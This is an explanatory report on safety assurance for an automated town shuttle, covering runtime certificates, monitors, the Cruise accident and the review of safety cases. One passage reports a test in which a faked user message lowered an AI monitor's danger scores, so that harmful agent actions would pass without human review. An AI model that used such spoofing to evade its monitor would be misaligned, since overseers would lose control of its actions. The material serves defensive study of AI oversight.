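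The result depends on the quality of the tool and on who decides what counts as a failure:

| Who decides whether a test failed | Unsafe after testing | Unsafe after testing and a proof that succeeds for 1 safe shuttle in 5 | Unsafe after testing and a proof that succeeds for every safe shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers using the developer's formula | 1.6% | 3.8% | 1.1% |
| Testers using their own criterion, which catches 95% of unsafe shuttles in both groups | 0.55% | 0.2% | 0.06% |

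Even a perfect proof tool helps only a little in the first row, because every unsafe shuttle that remains comes from the weak formula. In Littlewood and Wright's model, likewise, doubt about the specification is likely to increase doubt about how the testers judge success. They take no position on whether a supportive second leg lowers confidence in real assessments. Still, people who have not seen the formula should decide what counts as a failed test, since this precaution takes little effort.

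### Dividing the work, and how far to trust the estimates

Software can do most of the routine work, including generating millions of encounters, simulating them, searching for combinations missing from the sample and calculating the bounds. But a simulator also relies on a model, so a person has to check where its braking figure came from. If the simulated streets are always dry, the shuttle could complete 4.6 billion encounters without a failure and still be unsafe in heavy rain.

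People also have to supply some numbers that appear to be calculated. Levy and Perl weight each disturbance by how often the vehicle will meet it, so an error in those weights changes the certified risk. Software can estimate some weights from weather records and traffic counts, but people have to judge whether last year's records will match next year's operating conditions.

It is even harder to notice scenarios that nobody has sampled. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an accident in San Francisco in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a driverless car operated by Cruise, which dragged the victim several yards. A test programme built around pedestrians in front of the vehicle could run for years without testing what happens when one is underneath it. Someone from the fire service might have thought of this case, which is a good reason to show the list of scenarios to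 people outside the project.

All of this relies on experts, who may be overconfident. Their estimates of the backup's imperfection and of *C* largely determine the result, and there is little evidence on how accurate such estimates are. Littlewood and Rushby admitted in 2012 that nobody had experience of assessing probabilities of imperfection. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) conjectures that high confidence would be very hard to reach even for the individual claims at the bottom of a safety argument, particularly claims about the future. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) propose a method for combining such estimates across a whole argument, but combining them does not make the individual estimates more accurate.

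An assessor's accuracy is difficult to check. A weather forecaster who gives a 10 per cent chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and can compare hundreds of forecasts with the results. If an assessor gives proved backups a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, confirming that figure with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300 of them, all eventually shown to be perfect, and no assessor is likely to see that many.

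The evidence on how well people judge software is mixed. Fonseca and colleagues found faults in all three of the proved prototypes they studied, so anyone who had given each a 1 in 100 chance of being faulty would have been badly wrong. Levy and Perl report that no commercial airliner crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under the aviation standard DO-178, which suggests that assessors can judge conventional software well. But that count excludes cases like the A320 crash at Warsaw, where the logic did what its designers had specified.

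British assessors guard against overconfidence by limiting how small a failure probability a developer can claim. According to Littlewood and Rushby, the limit is commonly about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 for any system, however good the evidence looks. This is crude, but it prevents a developer from multiplying several optimistic estimates to claim one failure in a billion.

For the shuttle, it would be sensible to ask experts mainly to identify omissions and give reasons, and to replace their numbers with measurements wherever possible. Even *C* can be partly tested. If the complete shuttle, with its planner, backup, sensors and brakes, handles 3,000 independent demands on the town's streets without a failure, the developer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000. This bound doesn't rely on anyone's estimate of *C*, and it covers failures caused by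 any assumption that the planner and backup share, but it is valid only if enough of the demands took place in the rain.

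## Letting certificates permit or stop operation while the system runs

Tests in the rain can show how well the shuttle brakes on a wet street, but not whether the street is wet this morning. An authority approving the shuttle before it enters service could allow only a speed that is safe on the worst day of the year, but the service would then be slow on every other day. It could instead approve several speeds, each with its own conditions, and let software check during the journey which conditions hold.

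### Why one approval does not last

Approval before service covers a fixed system in circumstances that people foresaw, but some systems change their own behaviour during operation. Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2015) argue in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* that such systems need assurance throughout their lives, because the requirements must hold before, during and after each change. They also see an advantage in checking during operation. Before approval, a developer has to consider every combination of load, tyre wear and weather. During operation, each has only one value at a time, so there is much less to check.

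A similar problem arises when a system has to work with new partners. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2015) describes farm machinery in which a baler controls the speed and steering of the tractor that pulls it. There are too many makes of tractor, baler and sensor for anyone to analyse every combination beforehand. The products then on sale worked only in particular pairs that their manufacturers had analysed together.

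John Rushby proposed completing part of certification during operation. In *Just-in-Time Certification* (2007), he called for new approaches to certification, and in *Runtime Certification* (2008), he worked out how monitoring could contribute. Developers first write the safety argument as a theorem of the same form as a proof certificate: if the assumptions hold, the design meets the requirement. People establish the theorem before the system enters service, and software monitors some of the assumptions while the system runs. Rushby does not want monitoring to replace conventional assurance, and describes certification as "ultimately a human judgement" that perhaps should not become fully mechanical. In Rushby's view, conventional methods work well enough that accidents seldom happen in the conditions that designers anticipated. He proposes monitoring assumptions because a false one is likely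 to be the usual reason when certified software does fail.

### Conditional safety certificates

Conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, put this idea into a form that machines can evaluate. In the baler example, the procedure has five steps.

1. The baler's manufacturer takes responsibility for the whole combination and analyses its hazards. One hazard is that the tractor accelerates by itself while it is standing still.
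2. Engineers define several guarantees, from the most permissive to the least. Near houses, where bystanders are often present, protection against this hazard must meet a stricter level of the farm machinery standard than it must in remote fields. The example therefore has a guarantee for full automation everywhere, one for full automation in certain areas only, and a default that rules out automated steering and acceleration from standstill.
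3. Engineers attach conditions to each guarantee and join them with "and" and "or". Some conditions are demands on another machine, such as a reliable speed control on the tractor. Others are checks made during operation, such as the tractor's position on a map.
4. Safety experts, an independent organisation or an authority check the whole argument by hand. They issue the certificate only if the evidence shows that each guarantee follows from its conditions.
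5. When the farmer connects the machines, those that depend on no other machine evaluate their conditions first and pass on their guarantees. The baler's software then works out which guarantees it can give for the combination.

The software only evaluates formulas that people have already approved. It does not check whether the conditions are sufficient, so if the experts approved a bad condition in step 4, the machines will apply it in every field. ConSerts can also increase the work of approval, because the experts must check an argument for each guarantee instead of one argument for the worst case.

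Schneider and colleagues warn that a combination of safe components is not automatically safe, so one machine takes responsibility for the whole and some conditions concern the combination itself. They present the baler as an illustration and report no field trial. They also assume that the position check is safe, which may be hard to achieve with satellite navigation and a map that somebody has to keep up to date. A later overview, *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024), describes ConSerts as relatively lightweight after more than ten years of work on them, and identifies the lack of shared formats for exchanging safety information as a significant remaining obstacle.

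### The shuttle on dry, wet and unknown roads

A conditional certificate for the shuttle might contain three guarantees:

| Road | Condition, in addition to healthy brakes and sensors | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | Evidence that the brakes can achieve 4 m/s² | Up to 8 m/s |
| Wet | Evidence that the brakes can achieve 2 m/s² | Up to 6.8 m/s |
| Unknown | None | Stop |

The wet limit comes from setting the stopping distance equal to the sensors' range of 15 metres:

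*0.5v + v²/4 = 15*

The solution is v = √61 − 1, or about 6.8 metres per second. This is the highest speed anyone could justify, because it assumes the software detects a pedestrian instantly. If detection can take the 0.375 seconds the developers allowed earlier, the limit falls to about 6.2 metres per second.

Evidence about the road is harder to obtain. A rain sensor detects falling water, but wet leaves on cobbles may give the tyres less grip than water alone. The braking rate at the shuttle's last hard stop would be better evidence, though only for the place where it stopped. People have to decide beforehand how recent and how close that measurement must be. They also have to plan for the change from one guarantee to another. If the shuttle reaches a wet stretch at 8 metres per second, it needs half a second before the brakes act and another 0.6 seconds to slow to 6.8, and for those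 1.1 seconds it could not stop within its sensors' range. The certificate should therefore require the shuttle to slow down before it reaches the wet stretch.

Composition would matter if the town put a camera at a corner where parked vans hide the pavement. The camera's certificate might guarantee that it reports anyone behind the vans within 0.2 seconds, provided that its lens is clean and the network is working. The shuttle's certificate could require this guarantee before the shuttle may pass the vans at more than a crawl. If the lens is dirty, the camera withdraws its guarantee and the shuttle slows down. But if both machines are working properly and their clocks differ by a second, the shuttle would act on positions a second out of date. The certificate therefore needs a condition that the clocks agree, which somebody has to think of before the experts sign.

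### Detecting a departure from the approved limits

The self-certifying architecture that Fisher and colleagues proposed in 2018 compares two models during operation, one of the system's own parts and one of the limits under which people certified it, and relies less on a list of approved alternatives. In their worked example, a drone must report its status to its operator at least once a second. When the drone's software detects that antenna damage has left it unable to meet this requirement, it looks for a remedy. The antenna may still be able to send but not receive, in which case the drone still meets the requirement. If nothing works, the drone makes an emergency landing.

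This "self-certification" only detects a departure from the certified limits. Fisher and colleagues planned to write the first monitors by hand, since extracting them automatically from long safety documents would be very complicated. They ran no experiment. The design also gives software more discretion than a ConSert does, because the drone chooses its own remedy. Fisher and colleagues suggest checking that choice before the drone enters service, using a model in which any part may fail at any time, but this check would still miss failures that nobody modelled.

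*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) is more specific about when a person may help. It proposes a Runtime Assurance Contract for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as editing code or preparing a medication order. The agent may act only if it passes every mandatory check, so a good result on one check cannot make up for a bad result on another. An unknown result counts as a failure. If a shuttle averaged its results instead, healthy brakes and a clean camera might outweigh not knowing whether the road was icy.

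Human review is an option only if a qualified reviewer can finish it before the deadline. Otherwise the agent must wait in a safe state or stop. A missing reply never counts as approval, and an approval applies only to the versions of the software, rules and data that the reviewer saw.

Zabolotnii tested the checks on invented cases in which a coding agent proposes to change a file. Of the 174 cases, 87 contained a planted fault, and 63 of those faults should have led to a block. A weighted score, with weights and a threshold taken from a software vendor's published example, let through 56 of the 63. With hindsight, Zabolotnii could tune the score to match the decisions of the mandatory checks exactly. This works when the threshold is low enough for any single warning to block the action, so the advantage of the mandatory checks is that they don't let warnings cancel out.

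The checks missed more faults than these results suggest. When an AI model from another company wrote 124 further cases without seeing the checks, the checks missed 35 of 79 planted faults. They missed 16 of the 62 faults that the detectors were supposed to cover, and strict rules for combining warnings cannot catch a fault that no detector flags.

There is much less evidence for the rule about reviewers. In 18 hand-written sequences, the full contract gave the intended result every time, while a version that assumed a reviewer was always available did so in 16. A later test of 24 simulated episodes never reached the point of deferring an action for lack of a reviewer, and an ordinary program with the same features did just as well. The rule makes sense, but nobody has yet shown how it works with real queues and tired reviewers.

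### A simple fallback, and a monitor that may be wrong

A shuttle with a learned planner and a proved braking rule as its backup fits a family of designs called Simplex. A monitor would repeatedly calculate whether the braking rule could still stop the shuttle in time if the planner kept control until the next calculation. If not, the monitor would immediately switch control to the braking rule. The developers need proofs for the monitor, the switch and the braking rule, but they can change the planner without redoing those proofs.

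*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar design to an imagined robot that inspects a nuclear store. A small controller stands between the navigation software and the wheels. It slows the robot above one radiation level and, above a higher level, halts it until people retrieve it. In both modes the controller ignores the operator's commands, so that nobody can override the protection by mistake. The researchers used a model checker to confirm, among other things, that the controller never gets stuck. The case study shows that such a controller can be small enough to check exhaustively, but the researchers did not test a physical robot.

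The switch and the braking rule both depend on the monitor. If it reports a dry road in the rain, the shuttle could hit someone even though both work as designed. If it raises false alarms, the shuttle stops needlessly. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 432,000 checks in a 12-hour day. With one false alarm per million checks, it would cause about three needless stops a week. Requiring two alarms in a row would remove momentary errors, but the shuttle would travel another 0.8 metres before responding to a real danger, and a dirty lens would still cause repeated false alarms.

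Some assumptions are also impossible to monitor directly. Rushby gives the example of a Boeing 777 near Perth in Australia on 1 August 2005. A unit that supplied motion data to the autopilot restarted with two faulty accelerometers, although the designers had assumed at most one would be faulty. The autopilot responded to essentially random readings, and the aircraft made a series of wild movements. A monitor for that assumption would have needed to recognise every faulty accelerometer, which is not always feasible.

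Rushby's alternative is to record how the software behaves in tests and raise an alarm when its behaviour in service differs. An unusual pattern may be a fault or just an untested situation, so logging it may be better than stopping the system. Learned monitors can be misled. Zabolotnii cites a test in which an AI monitor scored the danger of an agent's actions out of ten. A message faked to look as if it came from the user lowered the average score of a harmful action from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the score fell below the level at which the system would have waited for a person.

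It helps to monitor results as well as the reported health of the parts. In the A340 fuel incident, the backup stayed off because the definition of a healthy computer was wrong. A monitor can't establish that fuel will never arrive, since it might arrive later, but Rushby points out that it can check a deadline, such as the pumps running at least once an hour. For the shuttle, a suitable rule is that its speed must fall by 2 metres per second within one second of a full braking command on a road reported as dry. This check would reveal poor grip whatever the cause, but only once the shuttle was trying to stop. A hard test stop on an empty street each morning would reveal some problems sooner.

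### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

A fallback can also cause harm when the software misreads the event that triggers it. This happened in the Cruise accident in San Francisco, after a car driven by a human had knocked a pedestrian into the driverless car's path. Much of the public account comes from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. According to Koopman (2024), the law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the part of the published report on compliance and culpability, and the engineering firm Exponent wrote the part on technical causes. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and its parent company, General Motors, so the report is not fully independent.

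Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent found the car had correctly detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle before the impact. The car slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit her. According to Carrier Management (2024), most of her body then fell out of view of the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and the car's left wheel ran over her before the car stopped.

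If the car had stayed there, it would not have dragged the woman. But the software had classified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to respond to those by pulling over out of traffic to reduce risk. The car drove on with her underneath for 20 feet (about 6 metres), which Fortune (2024) says caused severe injuries.

Two further errors made this worse. The car failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, where it had little to gain from pulling over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her. According to the investigators' report, quoted by IoT World Today, an alert human driver would have noticed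 an impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

Cruise recalled software on 950 vehicles. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, quotes the company as saying that with the new version the car "would have remained stationary". That probably corrects this failure, but the general fault was letting the car move based on an uncertain classification. The software had tracked a pedestrian directly in front of the car and lost her at the moment of impact, so her position was unknown and it was dangerous to treat her as absent. A conditional certificate for pulling over could require positive evidence that nobody is under the vehicle or touching it. The car did not have that evidence, so under such a certificate it would have stayed where it was.

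A car that stays put in a fast lane after a collision may cause a second one, which is why engineers program cars to pull over. People have to decide in advance whether staying put or pulling over is more dangerous on each type of road. For a slow shuttle in a town centre, staying put after a collision is clearly the better default.

### Decisions that cannot wait for a person

A person looking at the left-side camera might have seen the woman's legs. The town can rely on such a person only if they can respond in the time the decision allows.

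In a 2017 driving-simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control from an automated car after a non-urgent request. Those drivers were already at the wheel, whereas a remote operator may also have to wait for the video, work out where the shuttle is, and finish dealing with another vehicle. But people respond faster to urgent requests, so the upper end of the simulator range is too pessimistic for emergencies.

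At 8 metres per second, the shuttle has 0.375 seconds to command the brakes after a pedestrian comes within range. In 2 seconds it would travel 16 metres and pass the pedestrian. If the shuttle had to wait 2 seconds for a person before braking, its speed could be no more than about 4.8 metres per second for it to stop within 15 metres. With a 26-second wait, the limit would be below 0.6 metres per second, less than half of walking pace. Software therefore has to make the decision to brake at any useful speed.

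The same reasoning applies to other decisions:

| Decision | Time available | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Brake for a pedestrian at 15 metres | 0.375 seconds | Software |
| Slow down before a wet stretch | A few seconds at most | Software |
| Move again after a collision | As long as the shuttle is safe where it stands | A person, who should also send help |
| Restart after a stop for unknown grip | Minutes | A person, or software if an approved condition now holds |
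| Approve a higher speed for wet roads | Days or weeks | People with the test results |

Schneider and colleagues raise the same problem for cars whose drivers may look away from the road but must take over on request. Many people doubt that this works, because the driver may need more time to resume driving than the sensors' range allows. They consider it cleaner not to rely on the driver at all. The shuttle has no driver, so it must be able to reach a safe state without help.

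Even when a decision can wait, somebody must be free to make it. Suppose one operator supervises 20 shuttles, and a sudden shower stops them all because their software cannot confirm their grip on the road. If the operator needs two minutes for each, the last shuttle waits 40 minutes. Zabolotnii's rule would expose this problem, because it counts the queue as part of the reviewer's availability. The town should plan for all the requests arriving together rather than for the average hour.

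### Software updates and drift

Evidence can lapse without any alarm. An update changes the system, and drift is a gradual change in the vehicle or its surroundings while the software stays the same. The developer has to work out which evidence each change affects:

| Change | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that may survive |
|---|---|---|
| New detection software | Tests of detection and of the complete shuttle | Proof of the braking rule, brake measurements |
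| New onboard computer | Claims about rounding and timing | Proof of the braking formula, brake measurements |
| Worn or replaced tyres | Brake measurements and the speed limits based on them | Detection tests, proof for a stated braking rate |
| A new school on the route | Description of the street, sample of encounters | Proof of the braking formula, brake measurements |

The word "may" appears in the last column because somebody must check for hidden connections. For example, new detection software might use more of the computer's time and so delay the command to brake.

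Software can regenerate some of the lapsed evidence. Abeywickrama and colleagues built a tool for properties that engineers check with PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in a model. When an engineer saves the file of properties, the tool runs PRISM again and writes a new assurance argument, with a separate claim and result for each property. Engineers therefore don't have to copy results by hand, and an old result can't remain beside a new requirement. The researchers also plan to sort claims into valid, invalid and uncertain after a change, and to estimate the resources needed to renew each one, but they have not yet built these stages. Engineers still add the links to monitors by hand.

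A regenerated argument can repeat a mistake in the property being checked. One property in the robot study is supposed to guarantee that the robot always switches to its cautious mode when radiation reaches a warning level. The formula requires only that, at some point, the robot is in that mode while radiation is at the warning level. A robot that failed to switch after the first nine warnings but switched after the tenth could satisfy it. The researchers use another tool to check the response to each radiation reading, so the error need not make their robot unsafe. But PRISM could check the formula after every update for years, and only a person who compared the formula with its description would notice the error.

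Herd and Heinemann use driving data to update confidence in a claim. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026), each claim has a belief, a disbelief and an uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r good observations and s bad ones, these are:

*belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)*

Their example is a program that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In development tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of about 0.956. During driving, the method checks ten camera frames at a time and counts a frame as bad if the program misses at least half the cones in it. Adding ten bad frames to the original counts would lower the belief only to about 0.952. The method therefore also moves belief directly to disbelief whenever it finds bad frames, so confidence drops at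 once and recovers slowly.

This is a sensible response to danger, but the evidence comes from simulations in which the position of every cone was known. On a real street, the software has no record of the pedestrians it missed. The method also counts a frame without any cones as good, so driving along an empty road increases confidence in cone detection. A shuttle that used the same rule for pedestrians would appear to become safer by driving through empty streets at night. The developer should count only frames that contain people, and ideally identify those frames with a separate sensor or by having people review recordings.

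### Who may widen a permission

These proposals suggest a rule that a machine may narrow its own permissions but only people may widen them. In Zabolotnii's contract, low confidence can reduce what an agent may do, but high confidence never lets it skip a check. The nuclear robot can halt itself but cannot leave the halted mode without people.

The rule allows the shuttle to return to 8 metres per second when the road dries, because people approved that speed and its conditions in advance. The shuttle could not raise its wet limit to 7.5 just because it had completed a thousand wet journeys without an accident. Somebody would have to examine those journeys first, and might find that hardly any pedestrians were on the street in the rain.

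The main objection is that needless stops also cause harm. A shuttle that halts in a narrow street may block an ambulance, and passengers who give up on an unreliable service may drive instead, which puts other pedestrians at risk. Zabolotnii mentions delayed medical care and unequal access to scarce reviewers. Schneider and colleagues note that fixed rules can make a car overly cautious without making it safer, and may even make it less safe. Some systems have no harmless way to stop. For example, narrowing a faulty drone's permission to fly means choosing where it comes down.

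This objection is a good reason to approve more options in advance, but not to let the machine relax its own limits. Suppose tests show that the shuttle can always brake at 0.5 metres per second squared or better, even on the town's iciest street. If detection were instant, it could then stop within 15 metres from about 3.6 metres per second. People could approve a slightly lower speed, instead of a full stop, for when grip is unknown. The shower would then slow the 20 shuttles rather than strand them.

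The developer should also record every stop and its cause, so that people can see which conditions are too strict. A machine that adjusted its own limits from this record would tend to loosen them, because the record would contain many stops that proved unnecessary and very few collisions, since the stops had prevented some of them.

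## Reviewing the safety argument with people and language models

The shuttle's developer now has a proof about the braking software, test results for the detector, brake measurements from wet and dry streets, and conditions that software checks on each journey. None of these alone shows that the shuttle is safe on the town's route. The developer has to connect them in an assurance case, and reviewers have to decide whether the connections are sound. Software can check some of the connections, and language models can comment on all of them. How much these tools help depends on what reviewers miss when they work alone and what they stop noticing when a machine advises them.

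### Where a certificate fits in the argument

An assurance case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines these terms in the usual way. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test report, establishes facts. An argument is the reasoning that leads from evidence or smaller claims to a larger claim. Engineers usually draw the case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

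A machine-issued certificate belongs at the bottom, where it supports one claim. Suppose the main claim is that, on the approved route, the shuttle fails to stop for a pedestrian no more often than the town allows. A small argument for it might look like this:

| Part of the argument | Support | What software can check | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking: the software commands a stop early enough for any pedestrian it has detected | Proof certificate | The proof is valid and covers the installed version | Whether the formula expresses what the town wants |
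| Grip: the brakes achieve the rate that the proof assumes | Brake measurements | No measured rate is below the assumed one | Whether the tests included the worst surfaces on the route |
| Detection: the software detects pedestrians in time, with a stated failure rate | Statistical certificate | The calculation of the bound | Whether the people in the sample resemble the people on the route |
| Completeness: the shuttle can fail to stop only through late braking, poor grip or late detection | Hazard analysis | Every listed hazard has a claim that deals with it | Whether the list leaves anything out |
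| The step from these four claims to the main claim | Written justification | The conclusion follows, once somebody has formalised the claims | Whether the formal claims mean the same as the written ones |

The completeness claim is easy to forget because no certificate supports it. A shuttle could satisfy the claims about braking, grip and detection and still hit someone because the cable carrying the brake command had come loose.

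Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, call this a side claim. They want each step to be deductive wherever possible, so that the smaller claims guarantee the larger one rather than just make it likely. A deductive step usually needs a side claim, which needs its own evidence. If the developer can't supply any yet, a tool can insert a placeholder claim, "something missing here", so that nobody forgets the gap.

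A program that finds every claim without evidence may still miss a claim whose evidence is about something else. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a father deciding whether a student called Tim is a safe enough driver to take his son to a football game. Tim's licence may come from a different state, or a testimonial may praise his driving but mention a minor accident that another claim denies. The case may also omit the condition of Tim's car.

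Murugesan and colleagues' method has the developer record an object, a property and an environment for each claim. A logic program then tests whether the claims fit together and explains why a conclusion doesn't follow. For the shuttle, the proof might concern "braking at 4 metres per second squared, dry road", while the main claim concerns "the approved route, all weather". The program can quickly detect this mismatch from the recorded fields. But if the developer writes "approved route" in both places, the program can't detect it, even though the proof still covers only a dry road. Language models could fill in some of the fields, but Murugesan and colleagues described that support as limited.

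In *Trusta* (Chen, Deng and Du, 2023), each claim has a formula, and a solver tests whether the smaller claims imply the larger one. *Trusta* reports that this quickly exposed subtle problems that people typically miss when checking by hand. The tool also asks a language model to suggest smaller claims, and the results were 50 to 80 per cent similar to cases that people had written. That figure measures resemblance rather than correctness, so a case could lack only the completeness claim and still be 80 per cent similar to a good one.

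Learned components make deductive steps harder to maintain. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover what such a component can do after training it, and that an outside supplier may change it in ways the system's owner can't control. If a supplier changed the shuttle's detector, the claim about detection would remain in the tree, still supported by evidence from before the change.

### Defeaters, soundness and confidence

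Bloomfield and Rushby compare the search for defeaters to the search for hazards. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence doesn't justify the claim, for example because all the brake tests took place on dry roads. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a recording of the shuttle driving past a wheelchair user it should have stopped for. The developer must show that the objection is mistaken, or change the shuttle or the argument to deal with it.

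Some doubts will remain. Under what Bloomfield and Rushby call the indefeasibility criterion, people may accept a case with remaining doubts if they have examined them and consciously decided to accept them. They must also be sure that no credible doubt is left that would change the conclusion. The standard is demanding, and nobody can tell from the tree whether the search for doubts was thorough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking a separate team to build a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe, which needs only one strong objection to succeed.

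For individual pieces of evidence, they recommend asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure of this, from the philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, is

*(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))*

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. The result is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for useless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim.

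Suppose the shuttle completes 3,000 test demands without a recorded failure. If its true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, the chance of this is about 97 per cent. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance is about 5 per cent. The measure is then (0.97 − 0.05)/(0.97 + 0.05), or about 0.9. But if the record leaves out the pedestrians that the software missed, a clean record is almost as likely for a bad shuttle as for a good one, and the measure falls to about zero. Bloomfield and Rushby generally advise against calculating such numbers and prefer rough judgements of high, medium and low, but it is still useful for a reviewer to ask of every test report how much more likely the result would be for a good shuttle than for a bad one.

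Assurance 2.0 assesses the soundness of an argument separately from people's confidence in it. An argument is sound if its steps are valid, its evidence is strong enough and its defeaters have answers. Confidence is how strongly people then believe the main claim. Combining the two in a single number can hide a broken step. If a reviewer is 99 per cent confident in each of five independent claims, multiplying gives about 95 per cent for the whole. If the hazard list then turns out to have left out the loose cable, the other four claims would keep their 99 per cent, but the main claim would no longer follow from them.

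Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, who examined 12 published ways of calculating confidence in a safety argument. They got implausible results from every one by making small changes to the original papers' examples. Multiplying confidence in independent claims is simpler and avoids some of those problems, but it requires very high confidence in each claim. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, seven components each needed 99.3 per cent confidence to give 95 per cent overall. A full case for a shuttle would have hundreds of components, so the calculation is more useful for finding the weakest claims than for deciding whether to approve the vehicle.

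### What reviewers miss

People find different flaws in the same argument, even when they look for the same kind of flaw. The clearest figures come from a 2006 paper by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, for which two of them separately read three real safety cases and marked the faulty reasoning. Two of the cases were preliminary, one for a plan to let aircraft fly closer together vertically over Europe and the other for the whole of European airspace. The third covered a store for radioactive waste in Switzerland.

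| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Different flaws in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical separation | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Waste store | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The figures for the waste store leave out one objection that the reviewers later agreed was mistaken.

In the case on vertical separation, one weak inference occurred 15 times. Reviewer B flagged it every time, while Reviewer A flagged the first few and then ignored the rest. If we count it once, the case had 15 different flaws. Reviewer A found 12 of them and Reviewer B found 4, and the weak inference was the only one they both found. Each reviewer also found two instances of ambiguous or misleading language, but not the same two.

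The flaws were not especially subtle. Three of the argument's four reasons for considering the design of flight crew training valid established only that somebody had specified parts of the training. Both reviewers noticed a more serious flaw in the whole-airspace case, which rested on the assumption that the whole airspace was safe if each area was, without considering what happens when a controller hands an aircraft to the next area. A shuttle developer could make the same mistake by relying on separate certificates for the planner, the detector and the brakes.

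This is weak evidence about reviewers in general. There were only two, they weren't experts in air traffic or nuclear waste, and Greenwell and colleagues used two reviewers to find more flaws, not to measure how much they agreed. Nobody knows how many flaws both missed. Still, a town that relied on a reviewer like B would have missed most of what A found, so it makes sense to use at least two reviewers with different backgrounds.

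Reviewers can also fail by approving a safety case without examining it properly. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which the original manufacturers had prepared under contract. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry published as *The Nimrod Review*, wrote in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that 40 per cent of the risks were not properly closed off or mitigated, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Officials signed off the case during a slide presentation. None of the people who flew or maintained the Nimrods at their home base had helped to write it, and very few knew that it existed.

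Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry's explanation that the safety case became a paperwork exercise because those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. The inquiry concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

Haddon-Cave found similar failings in military safety cases generally, which he called "paper safety". The safety cases were long and obscure, and gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked the process that produced each document rather than the quality of its argument. Large diagrams could also give a false sense of comfort. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, now includes the Nimrod shortcomings in an appendix to its guidance for inspectors.

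Software could prevent part of this. If a database records the status of every hazard, a program can stop anyone from marking the case complete while 40 per cent are open. But a program that writes fluent text could also let people produce a 500-page case with almost no effort, and an official who didn't read the version written by people is unlikely to read a longer one. Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable when used properly, but wanted them to be shorter and written in-house, with a major role for operators and maintainers. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases", since the usual name encourages writers to assume that the system is safe.

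One disaster doesn't show how often safety cases fail or how many accidents they have prevented. *Safety Cases*, by researchers at the University of York, considers which research methods could produce good evidence of whether safety cases work.

### What machine advice does to experts

Nobody appears to have run a large experiment on how machine advice affects reviewers of safety arguments. Much of the relevant evidence comes from medicine, and some of the most careful evidence comes from breast screening. There, software marks places on an X-ray that may show cancer, and a trained reader decides whether to call the woman back for more tests.

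In 2004 Eugenio Alberdi, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini and Peter Ayton reported a study in which 20 readers examined 60 sets of X-rays with the software's output and another 19 examined them without it. Thirty sets showed cancer, and the researchers deliberately included many cancers that the software got wrong. When the software had not marked a cancer, readers without the software made the right decision 46 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for readers with it. Readers with the software seem to have taken the absence of a mark as evidence that there was no cancer. Some of the gap may reflect differences in skill, because each group had different readers.

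Povyakalo and colleagues published a second analysis in 2013, using data from 50 readers who had each interpreted 180 cases with and without the software. The original study had found no significant average effect. In the new analysis, the software raised detection of 45 relatively easy cancers by 1.6 percentage points among the 44 less discriminating readers, but lowered detection of 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points among the six most discriminating. Six readers is a small group, and the researchers chose the dividing lines after looking at the data, so the exact figures may not be reliable. But the result suggests that an average can hide harm to the best reviewers' performance on the hardest cases, where a town would most want their help.

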